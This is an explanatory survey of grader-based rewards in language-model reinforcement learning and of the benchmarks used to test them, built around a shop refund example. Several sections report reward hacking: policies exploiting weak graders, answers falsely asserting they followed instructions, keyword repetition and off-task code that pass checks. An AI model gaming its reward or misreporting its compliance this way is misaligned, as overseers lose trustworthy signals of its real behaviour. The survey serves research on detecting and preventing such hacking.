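The usual argument for combining signals is that a second grader will often catch an answer that fools the first. Suppose two graders each miss 10% of forbidden refund promises. If their errors are independent, both miss only 1%. But if they run on the same model, or on models with similar training, they may miss the same promises, and the share that both miss could stay close to 10%.

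The formula for combining the graders' scores also affects reward hacking. If both graders must pass an answer, one containing a forbidden promise is rewarded only when both wrongly pass it. If the scores are averaged, an answer that only one grader wrongly passes still gets half the credit, so training can drift towards answers that exploit the weaker grader.

The earlier results give the argument some support. AutoRule held steady in a long training run while plain GRPO declined, though controlling length also worked. CGPO's coding scores fell without its judges.

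In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more directly by training Qwen3-4B-Base on medical rubrics with different graders. The model scored 0.296 on HealthBench with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the grader and 0.338 with DeepSeek-V3.1. Averaging the two graders gave 0.307, worse than using DeepSeek alone. The team then gave an advantage of zero to the roughly 5% of answers on which the graders disagreed most, which raised the score to 0.347. Disagreement therefore seems useful for detecting grader errors, but it can't reveal an error that both graders make.

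### Random and systematic error

Suppose a grader should give 1 to B, which respects the refund limit, and 0 to A, which breaks it. If it flips 20% of its verdicts at random, B averages 0.8 and A averages 0.2. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6, but B still scores higher on average, so training favours B given enough samples. If the grader flips a share $p$ of its verdicts at random, the gap is $1 - 2p$, which is positive as long as fewer than half of them are wrong.

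Now suppose the grader is right about 94% of answers, like the largest grader in Rule Based Rewards, but its errors follow a pattern. It passes "I'm sure we can sort something out for you", which customers take as a promise, and fails anything containing "offer a refund", including "I'm sorry we can't offer a refund". If A uses the first phrase and B the second, A always scores 1 and B always scores 0, so the gap is −1 and more samples don't help. Training also makes the first phrase more common, so the 94%, measured on the policy's earlier answers, no longer applies.

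*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the distinction as a sum:

$$\text{grader's score} = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $B$ is the grader's bias and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Hacking occurs when training raises $B$ while real quality stays flat or falls. A bias that adds the same amount to every answer is harmless, since GRPO subtracts the group mean. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) similarly treats a widening gap between the training grader's scores and a stronger grader's scores as the sign of hacking, because a fixed bias can't make the stronger grader's scores fall while the training grader's scores rise.

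Random error is a bigger problem when violations are rare. If 1% of answers break the refund limit and the grader flips 5% of its verdicts, only about one in six of the answers it flags is a real violation. A veto would then give zero reward to many more good answers than bad ones.

### How much error training tolerated

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) screened 52 language models as graders and chose 12 to train Qwen3 policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks came from HealthBench and from PRBench, a set of legal and financial questions with rubrics. They used three frontier models as the reference for measuring the graders' errors and scoring the trained policies.

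The table shows some of the results on hard HealthBench questions. "Gap" is the share of satisfied criteria that the grader passes minus the share of unsatisfied criteria that it passes, calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Grader used in training | Accuracy | Gap | Score, 8B policy | Score, 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |
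| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 81% | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

Qwen3 Next 80B wrongly passed about 44% of unsatisfied criteria and wrongly failed 23% of satisfied ones. It still trained the 8B policy about as well as GPT-oss-20B, which made far fewer errors. LFM2's verdicts contained almost no information, and the 1.7B policy it trained collapsed to answers of about one token. Random errors would produce roughly this pattern, since training keeps working until the grader passes satisfied criteria barely more often than unsatisfied ones. Plesner and colleagues also cite earlier work in which randomly flipping up to 20% of coding test results lowered performance by only about one point.

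The Qwen3 8B grader doesn't fit the pattern. Its accuracy was moderate, but every policy trained with it finished below its starting score, and the cause is unknown. A developer therefore can't choose a grader on accuracy alone. Grading with Gemma 4 26B gave the 8B policy 95% of the available improvement on average across the three domains, at about 1% of the cost of grading with the frontier models.

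Plesner and colleagues did not specifically test for reward hacking. They found that PRBench answers grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit, but they couldn't tell whether the extra text was useful.

### When a weak grader's errors grow

Some of those extra tokens could well have been reward hacking, judging by the work of Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader or GPT-oss-120B as a stronger one. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-oss-120B agreed on 92% of both.

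Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of criteria for which the policy had just started to get credit that all three frontier models rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain.

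This seems to contradict the cheap-verifier study, but the difference is more likely due to the length of training than to grader accuracy. Plesner and colleagues stopped their HealthBench runs after about 100 steps, whereas the decline with GPT-4o-mini began after step 200, with a similar number of prompts per step. GPT-4o-mini's agreement in medicine was also higher than that of several graders that trained good policies for Plesner and colleagues, although the two studies measured agreement on different answers. The two studies' findings are closer than their titles suggest, because the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini still finished above its starting HealthBench score.

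The errors were systematic. Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. In 36% of cases the answer met only part of a criterion, in 35% the grader credited something the answer didn't state, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the required one. The stronger grader made about a seventh as many errors, but in nearly the same proportions. Both graders are OpenAI models, so similar training may partly explain this. A second grader of this kind would probably catch fewer errors than the independence calculation suggests.

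### Checks against human judgement

Since these measurements use language models as the reference, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria in each field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for passes and fails. The strong grader, GPT-oss-120B, scored 80, about the same as the frontier models (79 to 81), while GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. However, the experts judged answers from GPT-4 models, and answers from policies trained against a grader are more likely to exploit its errors.

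In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a human annotator compared 100 pairs of science answers from a trained policy and its starting policy, without knowing which model wrote them. The annotator preferred the trained policy's answer in 72 pairs and the starting policy's in 6. GPT-4o, grading with the rubric, agreed with the annotator on 69 of the 72 pairs where both had a clear preference.

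The results from Mahmoud and colleagues are much less favourable. Even when the policy was trained with the strong grader, frontier models judging without a rubric preferred the starting policy's answer on 78% of medical prompts. With the rubric, the same models preferred the trained policy's answer on 86%. The two studies started from different policies. The one in the human check was a base model with no training as an assistant, so it had more room to improve. The annotator also saw a reference answer and the titles of the rubric criteria, which probably favoured answers that covered them.

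### Drift towards easy criteria

Even a perfect grader can only apply the rubric it is given. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, 90% of the weight was for including something and only 9% for avoiding errors or unwanted content. The policy trained on medical prompts with the strong grader was also judged without a rubric, on a seven-point scale, where it gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 2.9 for conciseness and 0.9 for factual correctness.

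*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces this problem to the weighted sum. Training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics raised its score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria, which were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in the text.

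The incentive existed before any training. When the untrained model's answers were edited, naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as rewording an answer changed it. An easy criterion adds as much reward as a hard one of the same weight, so a policy can make up for a missed decision by listing more items.

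The researchers then grouped related criteria so that each group earned credit only if the answer met all of them, and added conditions that cancelled a group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, well below the untrained model's 54.1. The size of the drop is uncertain because a language model scored both sets of criteria. However, judges from two model families also preferred the untrained model's medical answers when they saw no rubric. The cheap-verifier study measured success with HealthBench's rubrics and did not report the physicians' criteria separately, so a similar decline could have gone undetected.

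### Answers that vouch for themselves

A policy can also earn credit simply by saying that it followed the instructions. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes a policy trained with a rubric-based reward model. Of its 541 answers on IFEval, 56 included an explicit claim to have followed the instructions, compared with one from the starting policy. The share of prompts on which it followed every instruction fell from 72.1% to 63.4%.

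A claim in a response that misleads one language model grader could also mislead a second, but it would not affect a program that counts words. Adding code to a grader therefore gives better protection than adding a similar grader, at least for requirements that code can check.

For other requirements, a developer can make the grader cite evidence. *OPD Before RL* (2026) also found high rubric scores for answers that merely asserted that they were correct. At one late checkpoint, all eight answers received full rubric credit in 41% of prompt groups, so the rubric gave GRPO no training signal in those groups. When the researchers regraded answers with a prompt that required the grader to quote supporting text for each content criterion, the scores fell.

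*MetaRubric* (2026) found that a single wrong verdict can reverse the direction of training when graders give credit for content missing from the answer. Under the earlier refund rubric, the rude answer C scores 0.5 and has an advantage of −0.32. If the grader wrongly marks C as avoiding blame, its score rises to 0.85 and its advantage becomes 0.71, the same as B's.

### Answers that shrink

Rubrics that mostly reward content tend to make answers longer, but a critic that looks only for errors can make them shorter. Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, collected 200 incorrect solutions to maths problems from a small Qwen policy and had a language model turn them into a list of typical errors. During training, another language model checked each new solution against the list, and the solution earned a reward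 of 1 only if none of the errors applied.

The solutions became dramatically shorter during training. The likely reason is that a solution with few steps gives the critic little to object to. Weir and colleagues then added a penalty for a solution of length $n$:

$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{200 - n}{200}\right)$$

The penalty is 0.75 for a solution of length 50 and zero for one of 200 or more. It raised the best validation accuracy by 4.7 percentage points to about 20%, 3.8 points higher than training on verified answers. The validation set had only 340 problems, so 4.7 points is about 16 more correct solutions. The result also uses the best checkpoint from each run, so the gain may be smaller at a typical checkpoint.

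A length term can also discourage long answers. When Liu and colleagues penalised length during training with GPT-4o-mini, the average answer shrank from about 3,900 characters to 1,800 and the HealthBench score rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314. But in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, shortening answers by 42% did not improve the score on the physicians' criteria. A length term can stop a policy from omitting its reasoning or padding its answer, but it can't make a medical answer include the right decision.

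### CARE

A developer can also repair the rubric when an exploit appears. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy's highest-scoring answer to each prompt with a reference answer written by GPT-4.1. For each criterion the policy's answer passed, a language model judges whether the answer met it in substance or exploited a loophole. If the judge finds an exploit, it rewrites the criterion or adds a new one with a veto. If it finds none, it turns the most important difference between the two answers into a new or stricter criterion.

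In one example, a user asked for a sports broadcast script, but the rubric checked only whether the output was "a script". The policy returned Python code. CARE added a veto criterion requiring a broadcast script.

The experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base for 300 steps. With a fixed rubric, its win rate against the reference answers peaked around step 100 and then declined. Adding two general criteria against hacking delayed the decline until about step 220. With CARE, the win rate kept rising and reached 47%. In three repeat runs it rose from 24% at step 100 to 45% at step 300. The table shows the final results of removing parts of the method:

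| Training | InFoBench | Arena-Hard 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 81.2 | 2.0 |
| Fixed rubric, general criteria against hacking | 82.0 | 2.4 |
| Repairs only | 82.9 | 5.3 |
| Repairs only, no veto | 80.8 | 3.4 |
| Repairs only, no reference answer | 77.4 | 4.4 |
| Full CARE | 83.9 | 10.7 |

Without the veto, the InFoBench score fell slightly below the fixed rubric's. But the veto makes accurate detection essential, because a mistaken criterion gives good answers zero reward. In a human audit of 200 cases, annotators agreed with 99% of CARE's decisions when it had a reference answer, but only 67% when it didn't. The method therefore suits tasks where a developer can obtain a reliable reference answer. It made each training step 41% longer.

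CARE can't correct for an exploit until the policy has used it. Each repair applies to a single prompt and takes effect only when training returns to that prompt, about 94 steps later in these experiments. The policy can use the same exploit on other prompts until CARE repairs their rubrics too.

The same model, Qwen2.5-72B, both graded the answers and looked for exploits, so an error could get past both steps. If it didn't recognise "I'm sure we can sort something out for you" as a promise when grading, it might also miss it during the comparison. A reference answer that plainly declines the refund would make the difference easier to spot. But if CARE banned the original phrase, the policy might switch to "Leave the refund with me", and training would reward the new wording until CARE detected it.

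## Benchmarks for preference fit, rule following and constraint satisfaction

A rising training score may only mean that the policy has learned to exploit the grader's mistakes, so developers also test reward models and policies on separate prompts. Some established benchmarks test whether a reward model prefers the better answer. Others test whether a policy meets constraints and written criteria, or which instruction it follows when two conflict.

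### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts in six categories: factuality, precise instructions, maths, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties. Outside the ties category, the reward model scores four answers to each prompt and gets credit if the only right one scores highest, so guessing gives 25%. The overall score is the plain average of the six category scores, so the 160 prompts on precise instructions count as much as the 495 on focus.

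Each prompt in the precise-instructions category contains a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u". Code confirms that only one of the four answers meets the constraint, and the team checked by hand that meeting it hadn't made that answer worse in other ways.

The ties category covers questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one. The gap between right and wrong answers should also be larger than the gaps among the right ones, or training will mostly teach the policy to prefer one right answer. If a reward model gives "red" 3, "green" 1 and the wrong answer "brown" 0.5, the order is correct, but red and green are 2 points apart while green and brown are only 0.5 apart.

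The table combines results from Malik and colleagues with those of Weng and colleagues, whose reward averages a rubric, an overall rating and code checks:

| Reward model | Average | Precise instructions | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues' combined reward | 85.1 | 71.0 | 82.7 | 97.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 66.3 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.7 | 57.5 | 84.1 | 80.9 |
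| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 37.2 | 95.4 | 83.2 |

The averages for Gemini and QRM differ by one point, but Gemini scores 20 points higher on precise instructions, where QRM is only 12 points above guessing. A team that needs its reward model to notice broken constraints should use the precise-instructions score instead of the average. That score is based on 160 prompts, so a result near 70% has a standard error of about 3.6 points, and the top two models may be equally good.

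Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page covers 188 systems and lists the benchmark as not saturated. However, published scores aren't always comparable. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the ties category and sets aside 500 other prompts for developing its method. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives judges two answers at a time instead of four, which raises the expected score from random guessing to 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 90.1% on this version and 79.5% on the original.

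### RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a reward model can tell substance from style. The same language model wrote most of the right and wrong answers, so that a reward model couldn't simply recognise the stronger writer. In one example, a correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and a wrong answer changes "superposition" to "entanglement". One reward model gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong answer 4.47, but gave a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66.

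Each of the 1,327 prompts has a right and a wrong answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the three easy ones the right answer has the more elaborate style, in the three normal ones the styles match, and in the three hard ones the wrong answer is more elaborate. For the shop, a hard comparison would pair a two-sentence refusal with a long, formatted promise of a refund. A reward model that rated answers only by how elaborate their style was would score 100% on the easy comparisons, about 50% on the normal ones and 0% on the hard ones.

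| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 92.8 |
| Weng and colleagues' combined reward | 94.6 | 91.7 | 87.1 | 91.1 |

The best reward model of 2024 scored below chance on the hard comparisons, and its successor gets 86.5% of them right. Training on ordinary preference data still produces the old bias, though. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on an unmodified Skywork preference dataset, and the model got 87.6% of the easy comparisons and 42.4% of the hard ones right.

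RM-Bench's main weakness is its narrow definition of a better answer. Its wrong answers contain factual errors, failed code or maths, unsafe content or needless refusals, so a high score is weak evidence that a reward model can recognise tact or a good story.

### Whether a better ranking score gives a better policy

Developers use these scores to choose a reward model for training, but the evidence that this works is mixed. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after training. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and results after training, but they tested only four reward models and the p-value was 0.07.

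Malik and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons. They first had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers from a fixed policy. The average quality of the chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. They then trained policies with 17 of the reward models using PPO. Low-scoring reward models tended to give poor policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good ones. Some of the top scorers did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy did. The paper therefore recommends applying a leading reward model's recipe to one's own base model, instead of using the leading model directly.

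Lai and colleagues tested two judges that reason before choosing, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which scored 87.9% and 88.5% on the two-answer version of RewardBench 2. They then used each judge to supply the reward in a separate training run of the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose in both runs, but on outside tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

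The judges' reasons may explain the difference. Of RRM-32B's correct choices on RewardBench 2, 36.7% came with a reason that didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B. In the paper's example, a judge correctly chooses the kinder reply for someone whose presentation went badly, but does so because it has bullet points. A policy trained with that judge would learn to write bullet points. Two judges are too few to establish the cause, though Lai and colleagues also report better policies after training judges to give the right reasons.

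A ranking score also counts every mistake equally, as Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. Suppose one reward model wrongly ranks answer A above answer B, and another wrongly ranks a refusal in Latin above a refusal in Greek. The two mistakes count the same, but the policy often writes A and almost never writes Latin, so only the mistake about A affects training. In a simplified setting with one prompt, Shang and colleagues prove that wrong rewards for very unlikely answers have a negligible effect. Some mistakes even help, because scoring a mediocre but common answer too low can stop the policy from settling on it before it finds a better one.

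Some versions of ranking accuracy give more weight to harmful mistakes. These usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a reward model's susceptibility to reward hacking mattered more than its RewardBench score. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model mainly made answers longer, while a 72-billion-parameter model kept their length much more stable. A ranking test can therefore rule out poor reward models with little compute, but choosing between good ones takes a trial training run with each.

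### IFEval and IFBench

IFEval tests whether a language model meets constraints that code can check, such as a maximum length or a required keyword. It has about 540 prompts and 25 types of constraint. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) explains that researchers can report either the share of constraints met or the share of prompts whose answer meets every constraint.

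The second figure, called prompt-level accuracy, can be much lower. If a prompt has five independent constraints and the policy meets each one 90% of the time, it meets all five only $0.9^5$, or 59%, of the time. Failures usually aren't independent, so with the same 90% rate, prompt-level accuracy could be anywhere from 50%, if no two failures ever occurred together, to 90%, if they always did. "Strict" scoring checks the answer exactly as written. "Loose" scoring also accepts an answer that passes after code removes its first or last line or some of its formatting, so an opening such as "Here is your email:" doesn't make an otherwise correct answer fail.

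IFEval no longer separates good models well. By 2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues argue in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) that developers had overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraint types. Their harder successor, IFBench, has 300 prompts and 58 new constraint types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Its prompts contain at most two constraints, compared with three in IFEval, so lower scores come from harder or less familiar constraints rather than from more of them.

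In Weng and colleagues' 2026 tests, the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 85.4% on IFEval (strict prompt-level) and 35.9% on IFBench. Another open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, scored 83.5% and 50.8%. Training with the combined reward raised GLM-4.7-Flash's scores to 89.8% on IFEval and 57.3% on IFBench.

Both tests score only what their code checks. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) note in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* that nonsense can pass if it avoids the forbidden characters. Pyatkin and colleagues produced an example by training a policy only on code checks. When asked how a flower shop should price its plants and told to include several keywords, the policy ignored the question and repeated the keywords over and over.

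Their scores show how an average can hide this. AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers, stands in here for human preference:

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 46.7 |
| Code checks only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 52.7 |
| Code checks and a preference reward | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 | 49.2 |

With code checks alone, the average rose by 6 points while AlpacaEval fell by 12. The preference reward in the last row applied only to answers that had earned some credit from the code. It added 1 to the reward if the preference score was above 7 and subtracted 0.5 otherwise. This recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval, but the resulting policy still has a lower average than the one that repeats keywords, because two of the three tests measure checkable constraints.

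### ComplexConstraints and HealthBench

Expert-written criteria can cover requirements that code can't check. ComplexConstraints, from the data-labelling company Surge AI, has 75 prompts based on professional tasks such as scheduling and business writing. Experts wrote 1,559 criteria, with 10 to 40 per prompt. They tested each criterion by editing an answer so that the correct verdict changed, then confirming that the grader's verdict changed too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the grader marked "his heart" as a violation, so the experts rewrote the criterion to specify repeated stressed consonants.

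An answer passes only if it meets every criterion. On June 3, 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest pass rate at 40.4%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 38.7% and Gemini 3.5 Flash at 36.9%. Stronger models have come out since. A model can meet most criteria and still pass only 40% of the time. With 19 independent criteria, a model that met each one about 95% of the time would have roughly that pass rate.

All-or-nothing scoring suits a task where any mistake spoils the result, but it hides progress in weaker models. Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and raised the average share of criteria it met on held-out prompts from 57.9% to 73.4%, matching a model about 60 times larger that had not received this training. Yet if an answer had a 73.4% chance of meeting each of 19 independent criteria, it would meet all of them only about 0.3% of the time.

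The benchmark's main weakness is that it has only 75 prompts. A score near 40% therefore has a standard error of almost 6 points, so the June results don't clearly separate the top seven models. The experts also adjusted the difficulty by testing prompts on a frontier model, so the low scores partly reflect which prompts they chose to include.

HealthBench is much larger, with 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians, and it gives partial credit. Each criterion carries points, which are negative for harmful or unwanted content, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. As in the earlier medical training experiment, a response can therefore make up for missing the most important advice by meeting minor criteria. The shop would face the same risk if "declines the late refund" were one criterion among twenty.

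### IHEval

IHEval tests which instruction a model follows when its prompt contains several. It runs each task under three conditions. In the reference condition, the model receives only the target instruction. The aligned condition adds text that agrees with that instruction, and the conflict condition adds text that contradicts it. For the shop, the reference prompt could contain only the rule against late refunds and the kettle request. The aligned prompt could add an order-system note confirming the rule, and the conflict prompt could add a note with an instruction to ignore it.

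These results for untrained models come from Yang and colleagues, who used the benchmark to test their solver-based method:

| Task and model | Reference | Aligned | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language detection, Qwen3-4B | 95.8 | 79.8 | 4.5 |
| Language detection, Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0 | 95.4 | 0.6 |
| Messaging tool, Llama-3.1-8B | 92.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On language detection, Qwen loses 16 points when the prompt contains extra text and another 75 when that text conflicts with the instruction, so most of its trouble is with following the instruction that has priority. Llama scores zero on the messaging tool whether or not there is a conflict, so teaching it which instruction has priority wouldn't be enough.

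Averaging over the three conditions hides the distinction. Qwen averages 67.7 on rule following but scores below 34 on both sets of conflicts. These models are small, so their scores are weak evidence about the best current assistants. IHEval also depends on a clear order of authority, so it doesn't show what a model should do when two of the shop's own rules conflict.

### Rules in customer service and calculation

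Tau-bench is the closest of these tests to the shop's situation. A language model plays a customer, and the assistant has a policy document and tools for looking up and changing orders. Code then compares the final database with the correct one. In the successor, tau²-bench, the simulated customer can use tools too.

Mehta and colleagues report that GLM 4.6, an open model, scored 68.7% on tau²-bench's retail tasks. Training in CoreCraft, a simulated company whose tasks come with expert rubrics, raised this to 76.1%. A shop would also care about consistency. If every task were equally hard, a model with a 76.1% success rate would complete the same task three times in a row only 44% of the time. Tau-bench therefore also measures how often a model succeeds on all of several attempts at a task.

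Comparing databases does not check what the assistant tells the customer. In the late refund case, the database should stay unchanged. Answers A, B and C all leave it unchanged unless the assistant also issues the refund, so a false promise and a rude refusal could both pass the test along with the answer the shop wants.

CoreCraft's rubrics can cover such details, and the best published result on it is lower, at 30.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Some failures come from misreading the customer. In one case, GPT-5 treated a return request as a cancellation, although the customer had written that the package had already arrived.

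RuleArena tests models on longer and more complicated rulebooks. Models calculate airline baggage fees and income tax, and decide whether basketball transactions comply with league rules. Each problem has a definite answer, so scoring needs little judgement. The benchmark tests calculations well, such as checking whether 41 days is more than 30, but it doesn't test how well the assistant explains the result.

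### Logical consistency

BeliefBank, the collection of facts and rules used in the semantic-loss experiments, tests whether a model's statements are consistent with each other. The score is the share of applicable rules that the model's answers satisfy. Small trained models already satisfy nearly all the implications.

An average can hide a failure here too. The Llama 2 version trained only on implications had a higher average than a much larger untrained model, even though it almost completely ignored the word "not". Each kind of rule therefore needs its own score. These scores should be reported alongside accuracy, because a shop assistant that tells every customer the return period is 60 days would be perfectly consistent even if that were false.

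### Benchmarks that share a grader with the reward

If the same grader supplies the reward and scores the benchmark, it will miss the same vaguely worded refund promises both times. The measured violation rate can then fall to zero while customers keep receiving these promises, and even testing on new prompts wouldn't reveal the problem.

In the Rule Based Rewards experiments, the safety gain measured with the team's own propositions was three times as large as the gain measured with a separate classifier.

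The *R-Align* test of judges' reasons has a similar weakness. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and also decided whether each judge's reason matched them. It had the lowest mismatch rate of any judge, at 1.7% on RewardBench 2. Gemini may well be the best judge, but it had the advantage of being compared with its own explanations. Lai and colleagues checked its verdicts against human annotators, which supports the verdicts but doesn't remove that advantage.

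Mehta and colleagues also test their training method on other teams' benchmarks, using those teams' grading procedures. Qwen3-4B gained 8.4 points on AdvancedIF, which tests complex instructions, and 10.1 points on MultiChallenge, which uses longer conversations. These results are better evidence for the method because shared grader errors are a less likely explanation for the gains. The exact size of the gains is uncertain because both come from a single training run.

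### Testing all three signals together

None of these benchmarks tests cases where human preference, a written rule and a formal constraint conflict and the right answer is known. Some were designed to avoid conflict. Malik and colleagues made sure that the answer meeting a precise instruction was also good in other respects, and Pyatkin and colleagues checked IFBench for prompts where a model could satisfy either the request or the constraint but not both.

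Other benchmarks cover part of the problem. RM-Bench's hard comparisons pair a correct answer with an incorrect one in a more attractive style, and IHEval tests how models handle conflicting instructions. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) introduces VIFBench, which has 820 answers with labels for individual constraints. Its creators first tried a benchmark with preference labels, but found that "preference does not indicate instruction following".

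A full test could start with eight answers to the kettle request, covering every combination of popular or unpopular, blaming or not blaming, and forbidden or allowed. The test would have to measure popularity among people who hadn't seen the shop's policy, since otherwise their choices would already reflect the rules. The shop would also need to set the priorities before testing any model. Here the refund limit comes first, then the rule about blame, then popularity.

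Eight answers make 28 pairs. In 19 of them, one answer is at least as good on all three signals, so even a crude reward should rank them correctly. The signals conflict in the other nine. A reward that counts how many signals an answer satisfies gets two of these right, ties on six and gets one wrong. The error is on A and C, where it prefers the warm but forbidden refund to the rude refusal. A and B are one of the ties. With half a point for each tie, this reward scores 86% on all 28 pairs but 56% on the nine conflicts, so the test should report the conflicts separately.

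Each prompt would also need a second version with one fact changed. If the customer bought the kettle 20 days ago, for example, the refund is allowed and A becomes the right answer. An assistant that always refuses would pass the original prompt but fail this version. Code can supply the dates, but people should judge whether an answer makes a promise or blames the customer, at least for a sample large enough to measure the errors of any grader that replaces them. If informed judges can't agree on whether an answer blames the customer, the test should leave that answer out because its correct label is unknown.
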